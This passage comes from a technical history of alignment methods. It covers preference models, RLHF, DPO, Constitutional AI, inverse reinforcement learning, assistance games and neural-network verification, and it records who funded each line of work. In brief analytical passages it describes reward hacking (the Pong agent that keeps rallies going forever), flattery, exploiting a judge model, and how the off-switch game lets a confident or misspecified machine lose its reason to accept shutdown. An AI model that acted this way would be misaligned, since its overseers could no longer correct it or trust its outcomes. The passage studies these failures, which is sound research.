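Pooling the two judges' choices destroyed much of the information in them. Guessing every choice by coin toss gives a total loss of 30 × ln 2 = 20.79. The pooled strengths reduce it only to 20.26, so on the pooled data the diets hardly seem to matter. Giving each judge a separate set of strengths reduces it to 16.01. Bradley's test for disagreement uses twice the difference between the pooled and separate losses, 2 × (20.256 − 16.006) = 8.50. (The scanned report shows 8.30, which does not match its own totals.) If the judges had the same tastes, a value this large would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Most of the signal comes from Judge 1, who clearly disliked diet A, while Judge 2's leaning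 towards A could easily be chance. These probabilities are rough, with only 15 choices per judge, but the experiment is a complete example of the problem of pooling judges who disagree, which returned with language models.

### What a single score assumes

Four items form six pairs and so have six separate win probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model describes them with only three free parameters. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Bradley's test of fit checks whether the model describes the data adequately despite this simplification. On 372 comparisons of four versions of a food product, the test gave no reason to doubt the model. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well, and when it failed, one product often had a characteristic the others lacked.

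In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about how people choose, which he called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The assumption is, roughly, that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. The formula then extends to any number of options, with the probability of choosing one equal to its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths.

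*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives an example where the assumption fails. People offered a bicycle or a pony choose each half the time. The seller then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. One would expect half the people to still choose the pony and the rest to divide between the bicycles. Luce's formula instead gives each option a third, because it uses only the strength of each option and ignores the similarity between the bicycles.

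Daniel McFadden, a Berkeley economist who later shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, turned these ideas into a standard forecasting tool. The paper lists five NSF grants behind the research. In Access Magazine, he describes the method's "acid test" on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. His team surveyed travellers before it opened, fitted a model to their individual choices, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. An NSF grant paid for most of the project. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus.

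McFadden points out in his survey that Thurstone's model uses the same mathematics to describe two different situations. In one, the same person is asked repeatedly and sometimes prefers one option, sometimes the other. In the other, people are picked at random from a population with different but fixed preferences, and each is asked once. A set of single choices from many people therefore cannot show whether a 70–30 split comes from hesitation or from disagreement. This makes little difference for predicting how many people will take a train, but it matters a great deal for reward models, which are used to train a system to please "the" chooser.

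### Learning from judgements before 2017

Statisticians used preference models to analyse choices people had already made. Half a century later, several small research groups began training agents on such choices at about the same time.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone built TAMER, the earliest of their systems, at the University of Texas at Austin. It fits a model to a person's signals of approval or disapproval and picks the action it predicts the person will like most. It does not add up future rewards, on the theory that the person has already considered an action's consequences when giving feedback.

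In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked people for comparisons instead of signals. Their agent demonstrated complete runs of behaviour, a person judged which was better, and the agent fitted a score to the judgements to choose its next demonstration. In Germany, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues argued that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. For example, a doctor can say that a patient's death is worse than a side effect, but cannot easily say how many points worse. Their 2012 method learned to rank the available actions in each state without numerical rewards.

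Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University trained an agent on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. They kept a probability for each possible target policy and used these probabilities to choose informative questions. They tested the method only with artificial answers generated from their own model of how a person would answer.

These groups worked at universities and national research institutes, so public money probably supported some of them, but affiliation alone does not prove it. The ideas are easier to trace than the funding, because the researchers who scaled them up said whose work they were following.

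### Training agents on an hour of human judgement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson's. To fit the reward function, they use Bradley and Terry's formula and cite both the 1952 article and Luce. This combination of use and citation is the strongest kind of link. They don't cite McFadden, so the NSF-funded work on travel is related to RLHF, but RLHF probably wasn't built on it.

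The agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots without access to the game score or the usual reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the two clips' total rewards. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agents on the predicted rewards, and the agents' new behaviour supplied more clips to compare.

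They changed the old formula in two ways. A contractor could declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each clip. (Bradley's 1982 report describes two more elaborate models for ties.) They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability became 0.9σ + 0.05 and never rose above 95%. Without this assumption, one careless answer about two very unequal clips would add a very large loss and distort the scores.

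With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in the robot simulations. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The method did well on some, but on Q*bert the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, which people can recognise far more easily than they can specify. Contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

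The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which confirmed one of Bradley's old complaints about marks. In the robot tasks, a network trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on scores, though in Atari neither was consistently better. The timing of the judgements mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to keep rallies going forever, which avoided losing points but never won any. This is an early case of the reward hacking that later became a problem in language models.

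The last step in this lineage was private. Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their acknowledgements mention no public funder. The lag from the 1952 article was 65 years, or 70 if the count ends with InstructGPT in 2022. The formula was ready in 1952, and most of the time since went into developing neural networks that could compute a score from raw images and reinforcement learning algorithms that could use it. The lag therefore reflects progress in those fields more than how long preference research takes to become useful.

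### From video clips to written answers

OpenAI then applied the method to text. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples.

InstructGPT (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) extended this from summaries to general requests. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so a single ranking supplied between six and 36 comparisons. The reward model learned from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and PPO then trained the language model on the reward model's scores. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.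 ChatGPT came out later that year, and RLHF became a standard part of training.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires a second network and an unstable training algorithm. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither. It follows from the RLHF reward given earlier, r − β ln(π/π₀), where r is the answer's score and the second term penalises drift from the starting model π₀.

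The policy with the highest average reward has a known form:

π = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model because there are too many possible answers. But solving the equation for the score gives

r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z

and Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels. The loss for a comparison becomes

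−ln σ( β ln(π/π₀) for the winner − β ln(π/π₀) for the loser )

Every quantity in the formula can be read directly from the two language models. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about 3 and −3, so the difference in implied scores is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the formula predicts that people choose the preferred answer 65% of the time. If people in the data choose it more often than that, training increases the difference.

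DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less computation, and developers adopted it quickly. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024. But DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with no reward model to score the new answers the model writes as training changes it, and the Pong experiment suggests why that could cause problems. The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so training can reduce it while making the preferred answer less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Developers can partly compensate by collecting new comparisons and running DPO again.

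### When another model does the comparing

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and for harmful requests this means paying people to read unpleasant text. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an alternative called Constitutional AI. Its "constitution" is a short list of written principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and a language model judges which of the two better follows a principle drawn at random from the list. The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these judgements and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The remaining steps are the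 same as in RLHF. People outside Anthropic often call the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same when a language model judges the answers using a list of written principles. The standards become easier to inspect than the unwritten preferences of 40 contractors, because anyone can read the principles. But the reward also includes the judging model's own biases, such as a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Bradley knew of this effect from human tasters, and his 1982 report sets out models that correct for it. Whose preferences count now depends on who writes the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, experimented with a constitution, or list of principles, drafted by about 1,000 Americans and found that it overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half.

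### Whose preferences the score represents

InstructGPT's developers discussed this limitation. Their contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one judge, to limit costs. The reward model treats any disagreement as noise around one true score, which may be right for careless slips but wrong for differences in values. McFadden's equivalence implies that such data cannot distinguish the two. Bradley and Terry's test can, but it requires a record of who made each choice and enough choices from each person or group, which the pork-roast experiment was designed to provide.

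In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that fitting one score to people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect orders options by how often they beat the others. In the pork data, for instance, diet B ranks first because it won 12 of its 20 comparisons. A Borda count can be a reasonable compromise, but developers who use it usually did not choose it deliberately.

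The rule can also fail to account for how much people care. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer X, gaining 1 unit of satisfaction from it, and 40% strongly prefer answer Y, gaining 10. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60% of comparisons and gets a score 0.41 higher than Y, even though average satisfaction is 0.6 with X and 4 with Y. The problem is smaller when people choose less consistently between answers they care little about, because their inconsistent choices reveal something about how strongly they feel.

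In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared the average satisfaction a trained model delivers with the best achievable, assuming that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. In the worst case, the shortfall under RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially as preferences become sharper. An alternative that looks for a policy no other policy would beat in a vote keeps the shortfall roughly proportional to the sharpness. The proof does not show how often real users come close to these worst cases.

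The way preferences are collected can hide disagreement before anyone fits a score to them. Also in 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. If all the answers people choose between express similar values, their choices can't reveal that they would have wanted something else. Asking the model for deliberately different answers made the variation easier to learn, and the researchers released almost 200,000 comparisons collected this way.

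One remedy is to fit a separate score for each group of users, or to let users choose among models. This works best for matters of taste, such as length or formality. It is less attractive when a wrong answer would harm someone else, and a model fitted closely to one person's choices may learn to flatter. Separate scores also require personal information about the people who supply the comparisons. If a single model still has to serve everyone, its developer must decide how much weight to give each group's score, and the comparisons contain no information about that.

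## Inferring goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

People's ordinary behaviour, like the comparisons they make, is evidence about what they want. Researchers have been trying to infer goals from behaviour since the early 1960s. So far this research has influenced alignment theory much more than the systems people use.

### From control laws to rewards

An engineer designing an autopilot normally starts with a cost, such as fuel burned plus distance off course, and derives the control law (the rule that turns measurements into steering) that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, instead started with a control law and looked for every cost that it minimises. He solved this problem completely for systems with linear, unchanging dynamics, a single control variable and a cost made of squared terms. Bellman and Kalaba had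 solved some simple cases a year earlier in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), a ten-page RAND memorandum.

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which later funded the Massachusetts project, partly funded a 1960 lecture by Kalman on optimal control. That makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that it also supported the 1964 article. The evidence for NASA is better, because in the mid-1960s it funded a study that assumed a human operator steers a machine optimally and tried to compute what the operator was optimising. So public money was already supporting work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, although the purpose was to understand manual control.

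Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question into AI with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They stated it for Markov decision processes, the standard model of states, actions and rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that explains a given policy or record of behaviour. Russell hoped this would help machines learn tasks from experts and help scientists explain what people and animals are trying to achieve.

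### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a woman can be in the kitchen or the garden, and at each step she can stay or move. She always goes from the kitchen to the garden and then stays there. Each step in the kitchen has reward k, each step in the garden has reward g, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Staying in the garden forever is worth 10g. From the kitchen, going at once is worth k + 9g, and waiting one step before going is worth 1.9k + 8.1g. Going at once is at least as good as waiting whenever g ≥ k, and under the same condition staying is the best choice once she is in the garden. From her behaviour, we can therefore infer only that the garden is no worse than the kitchen.

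| Kitchen | Garden | What the rewards would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | She likes the garden |
| 0 | 100 | She likes it a hundred times as much |
| −5 | −4 | She dislikes both, and the garden slightly less |
| 0 | 0 | She doesn't care where she is |

The differences start to matter when her options change. If a door opens to a library worth 0 to her, the first reward implies that she will stay in the garden and the third implies that she will leave, so a machine that had inferred the wrong reward would give her the wrong help.

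Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the margin rule gives the garden 1 and the kitchen −1. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but nothing the woman did supports 1 and −1 over 1 and 0.

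Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by not trying to recover the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent in each lane. If a learner's average feature totals match the expert's, then its average reward also matches, whatever the weights are. This is enough for copying a skill in familiar surroundings, but not for an assistant that has to work out what the person would want somewhere new.

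### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Real people also make mistakes, so no sensible reward makes all their behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by predicting probabilities. They described each taxi route ζ by a list of totals f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gave each feature a weight θ. The probability that a driver chooses a route is

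P(ζ) = e^(θ·f) / Z

where θ·f is the route's total reward and Z is the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible routes. Many distributions over routes have the same average feature totals as the drivers. This one has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as it can and adds no preference that the data don't require.

Fitting the weights is simple in principle. If drivers average six miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts four, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The all-zero reward no longer fits the drivers' behaviour, because it would make a long detour as likely as the direct road. With only two routes, the formula reduces to Bradley and Terry's.

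Earlier probabilistic methods assigned probabilities separately at each junction, so equally good routes could get different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes connect A and B, and two of them share their first turn. Those methods give those two 25% each and the third 50%, and the figures can change for the return journey. The maximum-entropy formula gives each route a third.

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the predicted fastest route. The best other IRL method reached 77.7%, so the advantage was small. The method had lasting appeal because it gave every route a well-defined probability and its fitting problem had no false optima.

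The 2008 article has no acknowledgements. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a 2009 follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues that repeats its results, acknowledges an NSF centre for quality-of-life technology and gives a grant number. NSF therefore very probably supported the method, although the centre mainly worked on technology for older and disabled people. In its review of related work, the follow-up also credits Kalman with posing the inverse problem, which documents a link to his work, but only in retrospect, 45 years later. Google researchers reported in 2023 that they had applied IRL to route suggestions in Google Maps, which is probably its largest practical use and has little to do with alignment.

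### Separating goals from mistakes

Even if people choose exactly as the maximum-entropy formula assumes, their behaviour does not fully determine the reward. Adding a potential-based reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change which policies are optimal, changes the total for every route between the same two places by the same amount, so the probability of each route stays the same. In 2023 Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data of various kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of possible rewards. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used.

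A second difficulty is that IRL needs a model of how people's goals produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the true relationship is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. Suppose an algorithm assumes that a student is patient when she actually discounts the future heavily. If she writes an essay the night before the deadline, the algorithm will infer that she cares little about her mark.

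Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest combination of goals and errors that explains people's behaviour is not enough to learn both from the data. They divided behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. The woman's walk to the garden fits a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for the garden. It fits a planner that always picks the worst action equally well, with a reward of −1 for the garden. It also fits a planner that goes to the garden regardless of reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

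These descriptions are about equally short. For a real person, simplicity favours the wrong description, because an accurate account of human biases is long, while "she wanted to do exactly what she did" is short. More data can't help, since all of these explanations fit whatever she does next. The developer has to add assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour, for example that regret is a sign of a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, but nobody has a complete list of them.

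### The assistance game

A machine that knows someone's reward must still determine what to do with it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, all at Berkeley, pointed out in 2016 that a robot which infers that its owner wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. They also noted that standard IRL treats the person as an expert acting alone, whereas a person with a helper often does better by teaching it. They proposed a game between person and robot called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call an assistance game. Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, two years after Fern and Tadepalli's work on learning from comparisons.

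In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and both try to maximise the discounted sum of a shared reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for the person's goal. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

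In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paper clip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paper clip 0.49. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would infer from two staples that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, for a total of 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She therefore does best by making one of each, which would be a small mistake if she were alone.

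In RLHF, an answer that fools the judges gets as much reward as one that helps them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the machine gains nothing by fooling her and has a reason to ask about her goal when the answer is worth the delay.

### The off-switch game

In 2017 the same four researchers applied this reasoning to shutdown. In their model, a machine is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off otherwise.

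Suppose the machine gives a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the bad case.

Waiting is never worse than the other two options as long as the person knows her own interests and acts on them. The machine's incentive to wait comes entirely from its uncertainty about the action's value. If it were certain the action was worth 10, it would get 10 whether it acted or waited, and would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

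The result fails if the person is unreliable enough. If she makes the right decision with probability q, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4, which exceeds 2 only if q is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer only if the person is more likely to be right than it is. If the machine is 90% confident, she has to be right more than 90% of the time.

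Defenders can correctly reply that, under the game's assumptions, a person is better off when a more reliable machine overrules her. But an off switch exists partly in case the machine's confidence is misplaced, and then people shouldn't rely on its own estimate of who is more reliable.

Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the machine's model can remove its incentive to defer. For example, if every goal it considers possible gives an action a positive value, it gains nothing by waiting, however harmful the action really is. The usual answer is to start with a very broad set of possible goals and never give any of them zero probability. This is sensible but hard to do when a neural network can only approximate the probabilities.

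Learning also weakens the machine's incentive to defer. In the example, waiting gains 4 when the machine is 60% confident but only 0.1 when it is 99% confident, so at 99% even a slight drawback to asking would make it act without asking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The loss of deference is harmless if the machine has learned someone's goals correctly, because it then needs little correction, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives reason to doubt that it would. The off-switch game makes a good case for building uncertainty into a machine's objective, but people would still need a switch that works whatever the machine believes.

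Uncertainty can also protect against badly written rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward an engineer writes down as evidence about the true goal in the environments the engineer had in mind. If the engineer considered only grass and dirt, the written reward gives very little evidence about lava, and a robot that takes this into account can plan cautiously to avoid lava.

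### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems, typically with about ten possible goals. Planning under uncertainty about the goal is computationally intractable in general, and the machine also needs a realistic model of how people behave. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attempted a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct block placed or removed, by either of them, earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

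PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, did badly. Most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which plans by simulating future moves. They trained a network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, and the assistant used these predictions to plan.

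They compared the result with two assistants modelled on how developers train language models. One predicted the player's next action, as a code-completion tool does, and the other imitated an expert human assistant. In tests with a simulated player, only the assistance-game assistant made much difference.

| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
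|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Plays the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others with the same fault.

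Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but did not compare the two, because judging single moves in Minecraft is too difficult. For language models, they suggest treating messages as actions. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the judge's verdict would be another stand-in reward, which a capable assistant could learn to exploit.

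This work had both public and charitable funding. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave a grant to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and NSF gave one to Dragan. Laidlaw held a graduate fellowship from the Defense Department, and Eli Bronstein held one from NSF.

Theory lags well behind the experiments. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), designing algorithms that provably learn to play these games optimally is an open problem. Finding the best pair of strategies is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. The paper offers learning methods for a narrower class, communication games, in which the two players reach the best outcome if one changes its strategy more slowly than the other.

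### IRL and the RLHF literature

Lambert and colleagues say that IRL is scarce in papers on RLHF mainly because of the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. They recommend comparing the two approaches and adapting IRL to open-ended conversation.

At least one paper close to the origin of RLHF is an exception. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 work on learning from comparisons and cited Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ziebart. They estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work, so they added recordings of people playing. In some experiments they also trained the reward model to prefer the recordings to the agent's own early play, which is close to IRL. The combination beat pure imitation on seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge,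 where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress. Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the game's score, so the results are weaker evidence about learning from human judges.

The reward model still used the Bradley–Terry formula. InstructGPT learned to imitate example answers, but its developers did not infer a reward from them.

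## Formal verification, from program proofs to guarantees about AI systems

No matter how a system gets its goal, someone has to check that it pursues that goal, including on untested inputs. Formal verification can do this, but only against a written specification. Researchers began verifying ordinary programs in the 1960s and neural networks of practical use about 50 years later.

### Proving a program correct

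In 1967 Robert Floyd, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, showed how to attach a logical statement to each point in a program and prove that the statement is true whenever the program reaches that point. Two years later the British computer scientist Tony Hoare turned the idea into a small set of rules. A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

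Hoare's own example divides a whole number x by a whole number y, neither of them negative, using only subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The aim is to prove that after the loop ends, x = yq + r and r is less than y, so that q is the quotient and r the remainder. The proof uses the invariant x = yq + r, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs.

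- Before the loop, r is x and q is 0, so yq + r = x.
- One turn of the loop changes yq + r into y(q + 1) + (r − y), which is the same number.
- The loop stops only when r is less than y.

When the program divides 17 by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the equation 17 = 5q + r holds at every step. The proof shows that the corresponding equation holds for every pair of numbers.

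The original proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the program finishes, which users would also want to know. If y is 0, r never falls and the program runs forever, yet the triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. To prove that the program finishes, the prover has to require that y is above 0 and show that r falls each time the loop runs without going below 0.

### Automating the proofs

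Such proofs are tedious for long programs, so researchers looked for ways to have computers do them. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson at Harvard published a method called model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble independently published the same idea a year later. Model checking works on systems with a finite number of states. Suppose two programs share a printer, and each checks that the printer is free before it starts printing. A model checker follows every possible order of events and finds one in which both programs see that the printer is free before either starts printing, so both print. It reports that sequence, which shows the engineer what to fix. The weakness is that every extra on/off component doubles the number of possible states.

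The other approach came from logic. In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a procedure for deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and Davis improved it in 1962 with George Logemann and Donald Loveland. Their version guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers use this scheme and add arithmetic, so they can handle conditions such as "x > 3 or y < 2". To verify a program, an engineer uses the solver to search for an input that breaks the specification. If the solver shows that none exists, the program meets the specification.

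Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner developed Z3, one of the most widely used solvers, at Microsoft. De Moura later started Lean, a proof assistant, which is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a mistake elsewhere in the software cannot make a false proof pass.

### A kernel and a helicopter

In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires on every input. This core decides which programs may use which parts of memory, so a single error in it can expose everything else on the machine. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code, and the team spent about 20 person-years on it, including the tools they had to build. They found more than 140 bugs in the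 process.

The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, so it did not rule out attacks that exploit hardware flaws. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in 2018, let programs on many Intel chips read memory they should not have been able to reach. Like other operating systems, seL4 needed a workaround.

DARPA tested the approach from 2012 to 2017 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which rebuilt the software of vehicles, including a Boeing helicopter, from verified parts such as seL4. In one test, professional attackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera but could not reach the flight controls. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British programme that builds on this work, that HACMS showed what was possible in principle but that the effort of proof has historically scaled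 poorly with system size.

The money behind this lineage is better documented than in most of the others.

| Work | Date | Who paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Putnam's procedure, and its improvement | 1960–1962 | US Air Force | Acknowledgements |
| Floyd's program proofs | 1967 | ARPA, later renamed DARPA | Acknowledgement |
| Hoare's rules | 1969 | Unclear | Post at a public university |
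| Model checking at Harvard | 1981 | NSF | Acknowledgement |
| Model checking in Grenoble | 1982 | Probably the French state | Affiliation only |
| Z3 | 2008 | Microsoft | Its developers' employer |
| seL4 | 2009 | Australian government | Acknowledgement |
| HACMS | 2012–2017 | DARPA | DARPA's own programme |
| Lean | From 2013 | Microsoft at first, later charitable donors | Its developers' employer |

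Microsoft contributed a great deal and gave both tools away. Public support did not always last. In 2021 Australia's national science agency, which had absorbed NICTA, stopped supporting the seL4 group, which moved to the University of New South Wales.

### Verifying a tiny neural network

A neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its rules, so there is no loop or design to derive an invariant from. Verifiers use the network's arithmetic instead. Most of the networks they handle use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

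Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x + 2)

b = ReLU(x)

Its output is y = a − 2b. Suppose x is the error in a sensor, and an aircraft holds its course as long as y is positive. The task is to prove that no error in the range changes the decision.

The simplest method passes bounds through the network. Since x + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so does a, and b lies between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on y of 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which is too loose to be useful because it combines a = 1, which requires x = −1, with b = 1, which requires x = 1.

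Splitting neuron b into its two cases removes the problem:

- If x is 0 or less, b is 0 and y = x + 2, which is at least 1.
- If x is 0 or more, b is x and y = x + 2 − 2x = 2 − x, which is also at least 1.

So y is always at least 1, and the aircraft holds its course. Neuron a did not have to be split into cases, because x + 2 is positive throughout the range.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, and with 300 of them there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so good verifiers try to avoid splitting neurons into cases. In the example, b never exceeds (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph. Substituting that line for b gives y ≥ x + 2 − (x + 1) = 1, which finishes the proof without any cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools carry straight-line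 bounds like this through all the layers on graphics chips and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford introduced Reluplex. The name joins ReLU to simplex, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities that George Dantzig invented in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the specification. It first lets some neurons violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if it keeps needing repair. The splitting applies the Davis–Putnam approach to neurons, 55 years after the 1962 procedure. Barrett had spent years building solvers of that kind. Intel partly funded Reluplex, so here too some of the money for the last step was private.

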